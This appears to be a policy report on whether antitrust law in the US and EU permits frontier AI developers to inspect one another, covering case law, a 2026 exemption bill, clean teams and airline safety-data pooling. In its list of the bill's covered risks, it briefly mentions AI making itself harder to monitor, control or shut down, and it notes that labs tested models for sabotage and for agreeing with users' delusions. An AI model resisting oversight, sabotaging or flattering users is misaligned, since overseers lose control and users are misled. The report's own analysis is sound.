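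Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering their reasons. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

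*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI developers. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason.

A mistake could still be very expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole amount. If an illegal delay cost customers $500 million, any one of the developers could have to pay the full $1.5 billion.

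### Exchanging information without fixing prices

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had checked with one another what they were charging particular customers. The Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not always harmful and so are not illegal per se. Courts look at both the industry and the information, and an exchange is riskier when a few firms dominate the market and when the information is recent, secret and about identifiable companies.

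In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a case to proceed against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data, even though the plaintiff did not accuse them of agreeing on what to pay. The court was concerned that each company could use the data to avoid paying more than its competitors.

Sharing information through a go-between does not necessarily avoid antitrust problems. RealPage sold software that used landlords' private data to recommend rents to other landlords. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, explains that the Justice Department's proposed settlement would let the software use a landlord's own data and public data, but not competitors' private data.

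An AI inspection would have most of the risky features, because there are few frontier developers and an inspector needs recent, confidential information about one of them. But the information would mostly be technical, which counts in the inspection's favour. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, because such information is very different from prices or business plans. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues the same is true of AI safety information.

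That works well for jailbreaks, but less well for an unreleased model's test scores, which reveal its commercial strengths as well as its dangers.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own market.

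AI developers would run into the same problem if they agreed to slow down because racing one another was unsafe. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

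In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to the engineers, because an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that.

Inspections are easier to defend under antitrust law than slowdowns because they can help competition. Customers cannot easily tell which model is safer, so a developer that spends heavily on safety may gain little from it. If inspectors could tell customers which companies kept their promises, developers would have more reason to compete on safety. A judge could accept this argument without accepting that competition is dangerous. The argument would be much weaker if the developers kept all the results to themselves, as INPO's members do.

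### The surgeon who sued his reviewers

American hospitals have long asked doctors to judge whether another doctor is competent, even when the two compete for patients. *Patrick v. Burget*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, is the closest precedent for inspection by competitors.

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. He had worked for the Astoria Clinic, a private group practice, but turned down a partnership and opened his own practice. The clinic's doctors then largely refused to send him patients, and sometimes sent them to surgeons as far as 50 miles away.

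In 1981, a hospital committee reviewed Patrick's work at the request of a surgeon from the clinic. It recommended ending his right to treat patients there, saying his care fell below the hospital's standards. A partner in the clinic chaired the panel that heard his case, and its members refused to answer questions about whether they were biased against him. Patrick resigned before the panel reached a decision.

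Patrick sued the clinic's partners, arguing that they had used the review to get rid of a competitor. A jury awarded him $650,000 on the antitrust claims, which the judge tripled. An appeals court found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith but overturned the award because Oregon required hospitals to conduct peer review. The Supreme Court restored Patrick's victory because state policy can shield private conduct from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises that conduct, and no Oregon official had the power to overrule the hospital's decision.

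So if California, for example, told AI developers to inspect one another but left the results entirely to them, the developers would probably have no protection from antitrust law. A state official would need real power to review and reverse their decisions.

Congress had already responded to the jury's verdict. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects medical reviewers from damages under antitrust law and most other laws if they meet four conditions. They must reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to find out the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their decision. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. The doctor can still seek a court order instead of damages, and the government can still sue.

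No equivalent law protects AI developers, and copying this one would be difficult. One way to meet its fairness condition is to hold the hearing before people who do not compete directly with the doctor. A large city has plenty of doctors who qualify, but almost everyone at a frontier developer competes with the company under review. Competitors could still collect the evidence in an AI scheme, but outsiders would have to decide what action to take.

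Patrick's case is a poor reason to avoid inspections altogether. The jury objected to how the doctors had used the review, not to peer review itself. But the case does show the danger of letting competitors decide whether someone can stay in business.

### Which parts of an inspection are risky?

A peer-inspection scheme combines several activities, and their antitrust risk varies widely. These ratings are estimates based on the cases above and general antitrust principles.

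| Activity | Legal risk | Reason | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a competitor | Low to moderate | Inspectors may learn its research and business plans | Exclude staff who set prices or plan products, and limit what inspectors report back |
| Exchanging test results | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Scores show how good a future product will be | Report only whether the model passed |
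| Revealing release dates | High | Competitors can plan their own launches around them | Give dates only to a neutral coordinator |
| Publishing ratings | Low to moderate | Competitors could use a bad rating to take customers | Fix the criteria in advance and let outsiders approve the rating |
| Expelling a member | Moderate, or high if companies need membership to do business | It could amount to a boycott | Use written rules, a hearing and an appeal |
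| Agreeing to delay a model | Very high | It limits output | Let each developer decide alone, or have the law require the delay |

Felstead lists planned release dates and prices among the commercially sensitive information that safety cooperation might expose. Inspectors rarely need to know prices, but they may find it hard to avoid learning release dates. A team called in to check a finished model can guess that the launch is near. Regular visits, such as one every three months, would reveal less, but some models would then be released before anyone had inspected them.

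Ratings are risky mainly because competitors can abuse them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on the society's safety committee. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salespeople used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, so an AI inspection body could also be liable for what a developer's employees did in its name.

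Whether antitrust law lets a group expel a member depends on what the member loses. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops expelled one shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. A voluntary AI safety club could probably expel a member, but doing so would be much riskier legally if insurers or large customers dealt only with members, which would also make the threat of expulsion more effective.

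Delaying a model is the hardest case for antitrust law. Felstead uses a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much the antitrust question depends on a plan's design. In their plan, a developer pauses work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until it is safe to continue.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low because the companies have not agreed to anything. A contract among the companies to pause could be illegal per se. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, a court might apply the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. A legally required pause does not violate antitrust law.

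Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause trustworthy help to prove an illegal agreement. Developers would want written commitments, a duty to notify one another, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. In many antitrust cases, plaintiffs have to infer a secret deal from suspicious behaviour, but here they could use the contract and the inspection reports as evidence.

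The same evidence would do less harm in a scheme limited to inspections. The developers would announce the scheme, and proving that they had agreed to visit one another would not prove that they had limited output. They could protect themselves by stating that each company decides alone what to do about the findings. Inspections could still have an effect, since a company that ignored a warning would have to justify itself to its board and perhaps later to a court. But if several developers delayed their models after a meeting about inspection results, a plaintiff could argue that they had quietly agreed to the delays.

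### Leaving competitors out

An inspection scheme could also harm the companies it excludes. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in 2026, has drawn this criticism. Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. It gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, so they could find and fix flaws in important systems.

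Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warns that Anthropic's project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, while companies with competing products may have to wait. CrowdStrike is a member, but smaller security companies are not, and it is unclear how Anthropic decided who could join. Members also share technical information and working methods with one another.

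The criticism is strongest when applied to what members do together. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from a particular company would not normally count as a boycott. An agreement between Anthropic and Google or CrowdStrike to keep a competitor out would be different. Singh does not show that they made one, and argues for government supervision rather than ending the project.

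Peer inspection would be more exposed to this complaint, because the members would presumably set the admission rules together. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google inspected one another, and large customers began to require certification from the scheme. If the three refused to admit a new developer, it could lose sales even if its models were safe.

The usual remedy is to admit any company that meets published, objective conditions. But AI developers have good reasons to be selective, since every new member adds outsiders who may see their defences. They would probably not want inspectors from a company they suspected of copying their models. The scheme could let such a company undergo inspection without sending inspectors of its own, though the monitoring would then be less mutual.

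### Europe asks whether rivals need to do the inspecting

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, applies to American companies that do business there. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The third allows such an agreement if it brings real benefits, passes a fair share of them on to consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in the market. The European Commission can fine a company that violates the article up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

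Hua and Belfield (2021) discuss in *AI & Antitrust* whether antitrust law allows AI companies to monitor one another. They think that better safety would count as a benefit, but that it would be hard to show that rivals need to do the monitoring, because a research institute or another independent body could probably do it without giving one company's secrets to another. They therefore advise AI companies to use an outside monitor and to use competitors only if nobody else has the skills.

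So the legality of peer inspection in Europe may depend on how good independent auditors are. Developers could point to the shortage of qualified auditors that worries Brundage and colleagues, but this argument will weaken as auditing firms hire and train more people. An American plaintiff could similarly argue under the rule of reason that auditors are a less harmful alternative to peer inspection.

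Hua and Belfield consider it even riskier to warn competitors before releasing a model. The warning would reveal future plans and could let the companies agree on a delay. They also see some risk in lending staff to a competitor, because the staff may share more than the project requires. To reduce this risk, they recommend strict contracts, antitrust training and keeping borrowed staff away from commercial teams.

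In 2023, the Commission replaced the guidelines they relied on. New rules that year also gave research partnerships between competitors automatic protection if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that share, and inspecting a competitor's security may not count as joint research anyway.

### Ways to get legal reassurance

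American companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start inspecting one another. They describe the plan, and the Department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. It can answer quickly, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it issued several letters allowing medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment and medicines.

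A favourable letter, however, states only what the Department intends at the time and does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In 2025 Felstead noted that no frontier developer appeared to have requested a letter, perhaps because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty.

The FTC offers similar guidance through advisory opinions. The commissioners can issue one if a question is new or important, and otherwise their staff may do so. The FTC can withdraw its advice, and a staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

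The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers stronger protection. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, they are also liable only for the plaintiff's actual losses rather than three times that amount. In the earlier example, the developers' maximum liability would fall from $1.5 billion to $500 million.

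Felstead thinks the law would probably cover joint work on safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. Inspecting a competitor's offices and security is harder to describe as joint research or production. The law also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it would not cover an agreement to delay a model. It generally excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales and prices unless the project reasonably requires them.

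Companies also used to have general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described some arrangements that the agencies would normally leave alone, including groups with no more than 20 percent of the market, and joint research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. Neither exemption would have been much use to a scheme that included most of the leading AI developers, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge all other arrangements.

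The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, opposed the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should say. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most experts in the Chamber's AI survey opposed an exemption for safety cooperation but thought guidance would help.

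New guidelines could specify which kinds of test results developers may exchange and how to keep inspectors from seeing commercial plans. Like the old ones, they would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw them.

### Is antitrust the main barrier or an excuse?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law discourages useful cooperation even when it would be legal. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules since 2024. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

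Their caution is understandable. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said when asked about that cooperation that it was "certainly something that we monitor". Assefi was also open to "creative solutions". Even if the government doesn't object, a company can still face a private lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that one filed in September accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

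Others think the companies exaggerate the problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing law lets developers cooperate on safety more than the debate suggests.

The companies' actions support the sceptics, at least on inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with their 2025 tests, and OpenAI has since said that it needs no waiver for safety work with competitors. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain why the tests covered only released models. But both companies also had obvious commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models private, and neither has said whether antitrust or commercial concerns mattered more.

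Antitrust law is probably the main legal obstacle to a joint delay, and it also makes expelling a member difficult. It is a much weaker reason to refuse inspections that leave each company free to make its own decisions. If developers want such inspections and antitrust law is their only worry, they could write down who would visit, what they would see and what they would report, and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The letter would not protect them from every lawsuit, but they would learn whether the government objects.

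## Should safety cooperation be exempt from antitrust law?

Congress could pass a law that would defeat customers' antitrust lawsuits against AI developers that inspect one another, whereas a reassuring letter from the Justice Department would not stop those suits. In July 2026, members of both parties proposed such a law for companies that work together on serious AI security risks. The proposal would probably cover most of a peer inspection, but it would also let competitors agree to delay their models, which is the main objection from critics of an exemption.

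### The cybersecurity precedent

By 2014, some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April, the Justice Department and the FTC said they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and companies remained unsure.

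Congress settled the matter 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for a similar law on AI. It argues that the 2015 Act may have changed the law little but made companies far more certain about what was legal. It gives no figures on whether they shared more information afterwards, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The article is also not neutral, because its writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill.

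The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information fits some kinds of AI cooperation better than others. That information is mostly about the attacker, such as the address an attack came from. A warning about a jailbreak or a distillation attempt is similar, but a peer inspector would learn about the company being inspected. The Act also gave companies no protection for agreeing to hold back their products.

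### What the 2026 bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, with one representative from each party. It applies to six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran could steal, distil, develop or use AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI could substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
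- AI could disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to harm security, public health or safety.
- AI could make it much harder for people to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI could improve itself, or help to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, for example by copying its weights, and either create one of these risks or benefit a hostile country.

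Competitors could exchange information or assistance to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce them.

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay can last. The Department could not make the notice public, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold a product back.

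Either way, the companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill's definition allows an "insubstantial part" of what they do to serve other purposes. A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to show that it probably met the purpose test and acted in good faith. This favours plaintiffs, since they normally have to prove their own case. It also means the exemption would not stop anyone from suing. A company might have to hand over documents and send its executives to testify before a court accepted its defence.

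The bill does not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices or costs. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), presents these exclusions as strict guardrails on the whole bill, but in the bill's text they apply only to exchanges of information and assistance. They do not cover joint delays, which the press release does not mention. This gap may not matter much, because a joint delay meant to raise prices would still fail the purpose test.

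The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that cannot prove their purpose. The court could also stop well-intentioned companies if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, has said that distillation helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. An Attorney General could therefore argue that a six-month delay by American developers would let China catch up.

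### Would the bill cover a peer inspection?

Suppose Google sends two engineers to Anthropic for two weeks to test whether a new model could help make a biological weapon, and to test its security by trying to steal its weights. The bill's definition of assistance includes personnel, and its list of security purposes includes evaluating, testing and investigating. Both parts of the visit would probably qualify, even though the bill never mentions inspections.

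An inspection of everything in a company's safety policies would fit the bill's exemption less well. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, some of the tests dealt with biological weapons and sabotage, which the bill would cover. Others measured how often models made up facts or agreed with a user's delusions, which are not among the bill's six risks. If such tests took up a large part of a visit, a plaintiff could argue that the visit failed the purpose test. The companies could avoid this by running those tests as a separate project under ordinary antitrust law, which already poses fairly little legal risk to tests of released models.

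The rule on using information raises a harder problem. An inspector might learn how a competitor gets its model to work on a hacking test for hours without losing track. The inspector's own company would keep the bill's protection if it used the method to make its model safer, but could lose that protection if it used the method to sell a better programming assistant. A developer would need rules for what its inspectors may pass on, and evidence that the inspectors followed them.

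The bill's exemption does not cover boycotts, so expelling a member would be as legally risky as it is now. A developer expelled for refusing to fix a dangerous flaw could still sue the other members for organising a boycott. The bill would protect inspectors but do little for a scheme that punishes a company for ignoring the problems they find.

The provision on joint delays might partly make up for this. If an inspection found that a model could help attack power stations, several developers could notify the Justice Department and agree to hold back similar models until they had better safeguards. It is less clear whether they could agree in advance never to release a model that fails an inspection, because their notice would have to describe a specific risk, and before an inspection they might have only a general one.

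The bill would also leave the other obstacles in place. Companies could still refuse inspectors, inspectors could still remember the trade secrets they saw, and plaintiffs could still use a damaging report in a lawsuit over an accident. European competition law would still apply.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Ten days before introducing their bill, Schiff and Banks tried to attach an earlier version to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a law it has to pass. The Congressional Record for 13 July 2026 lists it among more than 100 amendments that the Senate set aside for possible votes later. That version protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay. The bill of 23 July also explicitly protects the agreement to delay.

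*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But the exemption does not appear to have become law. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking antitrust experts whether AI companies needed one.

The bill had drawn broad support in July, with endorsements from Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI. Their statements were mostly about Chinese espionage and sharing information about threats. In September, the debate shifted to whether AI companies should slow down together.

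### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, but conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

According to AP, Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least make them possible. Officials could stay out of the discussions, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

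Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or new legislation to begin. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Under existing law, companies can discuss safety and test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had, but an agreement to limit the pace of development is much harder to defend.

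Republican leaders were hostile. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less.

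Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to the essay on the day it came out. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone.

The plaintiffs complain that the four tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Supporting an essay in public, however, is not necessarily an agreement to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them, which will be difficult if the companies keep releasing better models. The companies had not commented by the day after the filing, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

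Developers have a reason to want a law rather than a letter from the Justice Department, because no letter could have prevented the lawsuit. The bill would not have prevented it either, and if a court found that the companies had agreed to slow down, they could use the bill's exemption only if they had notified the Department beforehand.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", a moat being anything that protects a company from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

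Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's description has some basis because the plan the waiver was meant to support included industry-wide limits on progress.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of the bill argue that existing legal tools are too slow. A researcher who discovers a flaw that affects several companies' models needs to call the other companies that day. Getting a letter from the Justice Department or an opinion from the FTC often takes months, and the law that reduces damages for joint ventures works best for formal projects.

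Just Security also offers some direct evidence that fear of antitrust law holds companies back. It quotes Meserole saying that the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns, and had to be careful even when discussing how to detect it. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but the claim is specific, and the companies would have little reason to invent an excuse for not dealing with a threat that costs them money.

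Speed matters much less for peer inspections. Companies would plan a visit months ahead and sign a detailed contract, so they could wait for a Justice Department letter. They could still face a private lawsuit, but the risk would probably be small if the inspectors stayed away from prices and release plans.

The case for an exemption is stronger for some agreements to delay releases. In 2026, an executive order asked developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but each could lose customers if it waited while its competitors did not. An agreement to wait together would remove that risk and give the government more time for testing, but a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output.

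The bill should also appeal to people who distrust the companies. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies are using antitrust law only as a pretext for refusing inspections, an exemption would expose that. But they could still refuse for commercial reasons, and the public would then have lost some protection against collusion without getting the inspections.

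### The case against

The bill's critics have good reason to worry about its breadth. Many frontier models could help someone write a cyber weapon, so developers could often find a covered risk to justify a delay. They would have to prove their motives, but they would also hold most of the evidence. Suppose four companies had models behind schedule and agreed to spend three more months on security. The delay might make the models safer, but it would also spare each company from losing customers to whichever finished first. A court would struggle to separate the two motives, and customers might not know there was anything to challenge.

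There is less reason to take that risk if Miller is right that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey acknowledged that companies might avoid some useful cooperation without an exemption, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". The expert thought an industry standards body could handle safety under the current rules. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. The experts are anonymous, and the Chamber published selected answers rather than a count, but as a business lobby it has no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition to an exemption for business.

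The expert who worried about obsolete rules preferred guidance from the agencies, because it is easier to change than a law. But a new administration could withdraw the guidance after companies had set up an inspection scheme. Guidance has support across the political spectrum. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, welcomed the agencies' February request for comments on new rules for cooperation between competitors. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which study security threats, were among the groups that urged the agencies to address AI in particular.

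### Should the government be in the room?

Some people want the government to supervise safety cooperation or take it over. One expert in the Chamber's survey said the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and called for regulation in advance instead of an exemption. Hanley and Rao, who dismiss the companies' request as a ruse, propose a structure for safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

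Supervision would address the main weakness of the bill's notice requirement, which is that the Justice Department learns only what companies say they plan to do. An official at the meeting could stop the discussion if it moved from a dangerous capability to next month's launch. In a peer inspection, an official could also check that the host was not hiding records and that the visitors were not asking for more than they needed.

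Having officials attend safety talks would work only if they understood the technology and wanted the cooperation to succeed. An administration that saw the talks as a way to shut out competitors might send no one, or send someone to look for evidence of a conspiracy. Officials could also press companies on other matters, and each one who attended might leak secrets. If the government instead required a delay or an inspection, developers would not need an antitrust exemption to comply.

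Congress could also separate the two parts of the bill and exempt only the exchange of information and assistance. This narrower exemption would cover visits by inspectors and stay close to the 2015 precedent, but it would not let competitors decide together when customers get a new model. That would disappoint anyone who wants a joint slowdown, but peer inspection doesn't depend on one. Each developer could read its inspectors' findings and decide for itself whether to wait.

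## How do confidential intermediaries and clean teams let rivals share?

Competitors have two established ways to share sensitive information while limiting who sees it. A clean team is a small, separate group that may see a rival's secrets, under rules on what its members may report and what work they may do afterwards. A confidential intermediary is a neutral body that collects information from several rivals, removes the secrets, and passes on the rest, as the Frontier Model Forum already does to some extent for AI developers. Merging companies use clean teams, and airlines use an intermediary to find safety problems. But the US government has accused meat processors and landlords of using intermediaries to keep prices high.

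### How a clean team works in a merger

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs to know what the competitor earns, which contracts it holds and what it plans to sell. But the deal may collapse, and the two companies still have to compete until it closes. A clean team lets the buyer study the competitor without showing its figures to the people who set the buyer's prices.

The seller first sorts its information by sensitivity. JD Supra's *Back to School* counts research plans, revenue from particular products and detailed pay data as sensitive. Old figures, regional sales totals and departmental headcounts are much less sensitive, and the buyer's ordinary deal staff can usually see them.

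Lawyers then choose the team. FTC staff advise companies to exclude anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning, and to have outside lawyers vet every member, including late additions. Many members are therefore outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, but companies can also include some of their own employees. In the takeover of the waste company Renewi, a clean team agreement of December 2024 admitted named employees of the bidder as well as its outside advisers, according to Law Insider's *Clean Team Agreement Clause Samples*. They could use the information only to get approval from regulators.

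The agreement sets out what members may see and whom they may discuss it with. They read the documents in an online data room, which should not let them download or email anything. FTC staff advise sellers to release less in the early rounds, when many bidders are looking, and to check whether a bidder could work out a secret by combining several individually harmless documents.

The managers who decide on the deal get a report instead of the documents, and a lawyer reads it first. They might learn that a third of the seller's revenue comes from contracts that expire next year, but not the customers' names or prices. When the bidding ends, clean team members have to destroy the documents, and the seller can require them to destroy their own analysis too.

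Employees who join a clean team often agree to stay out of pricing and sales jobs "for a period" afterwards, according to *Clean team*, a glossary entry from the software company VectorShift. The FTC's guidance does not mention this restriction, so the companies have to negotiate its length.

The guidance describes two exchanges that broke the rules. The chief executives of two merging hair-transplant businesses repeatedly told each other about future products, minimum prices, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC allowed the merger but brought a case over the exchange. In the other exchange, two makers of aluminium tubes shared their pricing plans for individual customers, and the FTC challenged both the exchange and their merger.

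The hair-transplant secrets went directly to the people a clean team is supposed to exclude. The FTC does not mention a clean team in either case, so the cases are better evidence of what happens without a clean team than of how well one works. A leak through a team member's memory might never be discovered.

Clean teams also have an easier job in mergers than they would in AI. If the deal goes through, the buyer owns the secrets, so the team has to keep them from the buyer for only a few months. AI developers that inspected one another would remain competitors, and their inspectors would return repeatedly.

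### How airlines pool their safety data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has collected safety data from American airlines since 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for the programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. In 2019 the members included 47 airlines, 88 operators of business aircraft, 12 universities and five manufacturers, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2019).

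Airlines submit digital flight data, such as an aircraft's speed and height throughout a flight, along with safety reports written by pilots and maintenance staff. Analysts combine this material with reports from air traffic controllers and public records of traffic and weather, according to the ASIAS website. NBAA (2017) reports that the programme removes anything that identifies the operator before the data are pooled.

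If a cockpit alarm warns a crew that their aircraft is too close to a hillside, their airline might see it as a pilot's mistake. If ten airlines have had the same alarm on the same approach, the route itself is probably at fault, but none of them could discover that alone. The programme's first study, finished in 2008, examined these terrain warnings. According to the timeline on the ASIAS website, a joint government and industry safety team adopted three safety measures in 2009 because of the study.

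Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their own performance with a combined figure for the industry, but they cannot browse one another's records. A board from government and industry approves the wider studies, and MITRE's analysts carry them out.

Written agreements limit how MITRE may use the data. A 2012 statute also protects safety data that airlines volunteer, and ASIAS studies that draw on them, from public-records requests. FAA rules bar the agency from using an airline's shared flight data to punish it, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

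It is hard to measure how much safer ASIAS has made flying. MITRE (2021) reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and gives the joint safety team some of the credit. But ASIAS only began in 2007, so it can't explain most of that fall. MITRE also quotes Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, as saying that ASIAS "has directly contributed" to the country's safety record, though the FAA paid for the programme. The terrain study is better evidence because it shows that pooled data led to specific safety measures, though it doesn't show how many accidents those measures prevented.

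An AI version would lack two advantages that airlines have. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. There are only a few frontier developers, each with its own models, so an engineer might recognise a competitor from a description of how its model failed. Airlines also lose few customers by warning each other about a dangerous hillside, whereas an AI developer's account of a failure may reveal how it trains or uses its models.

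### What banks and hospitals share

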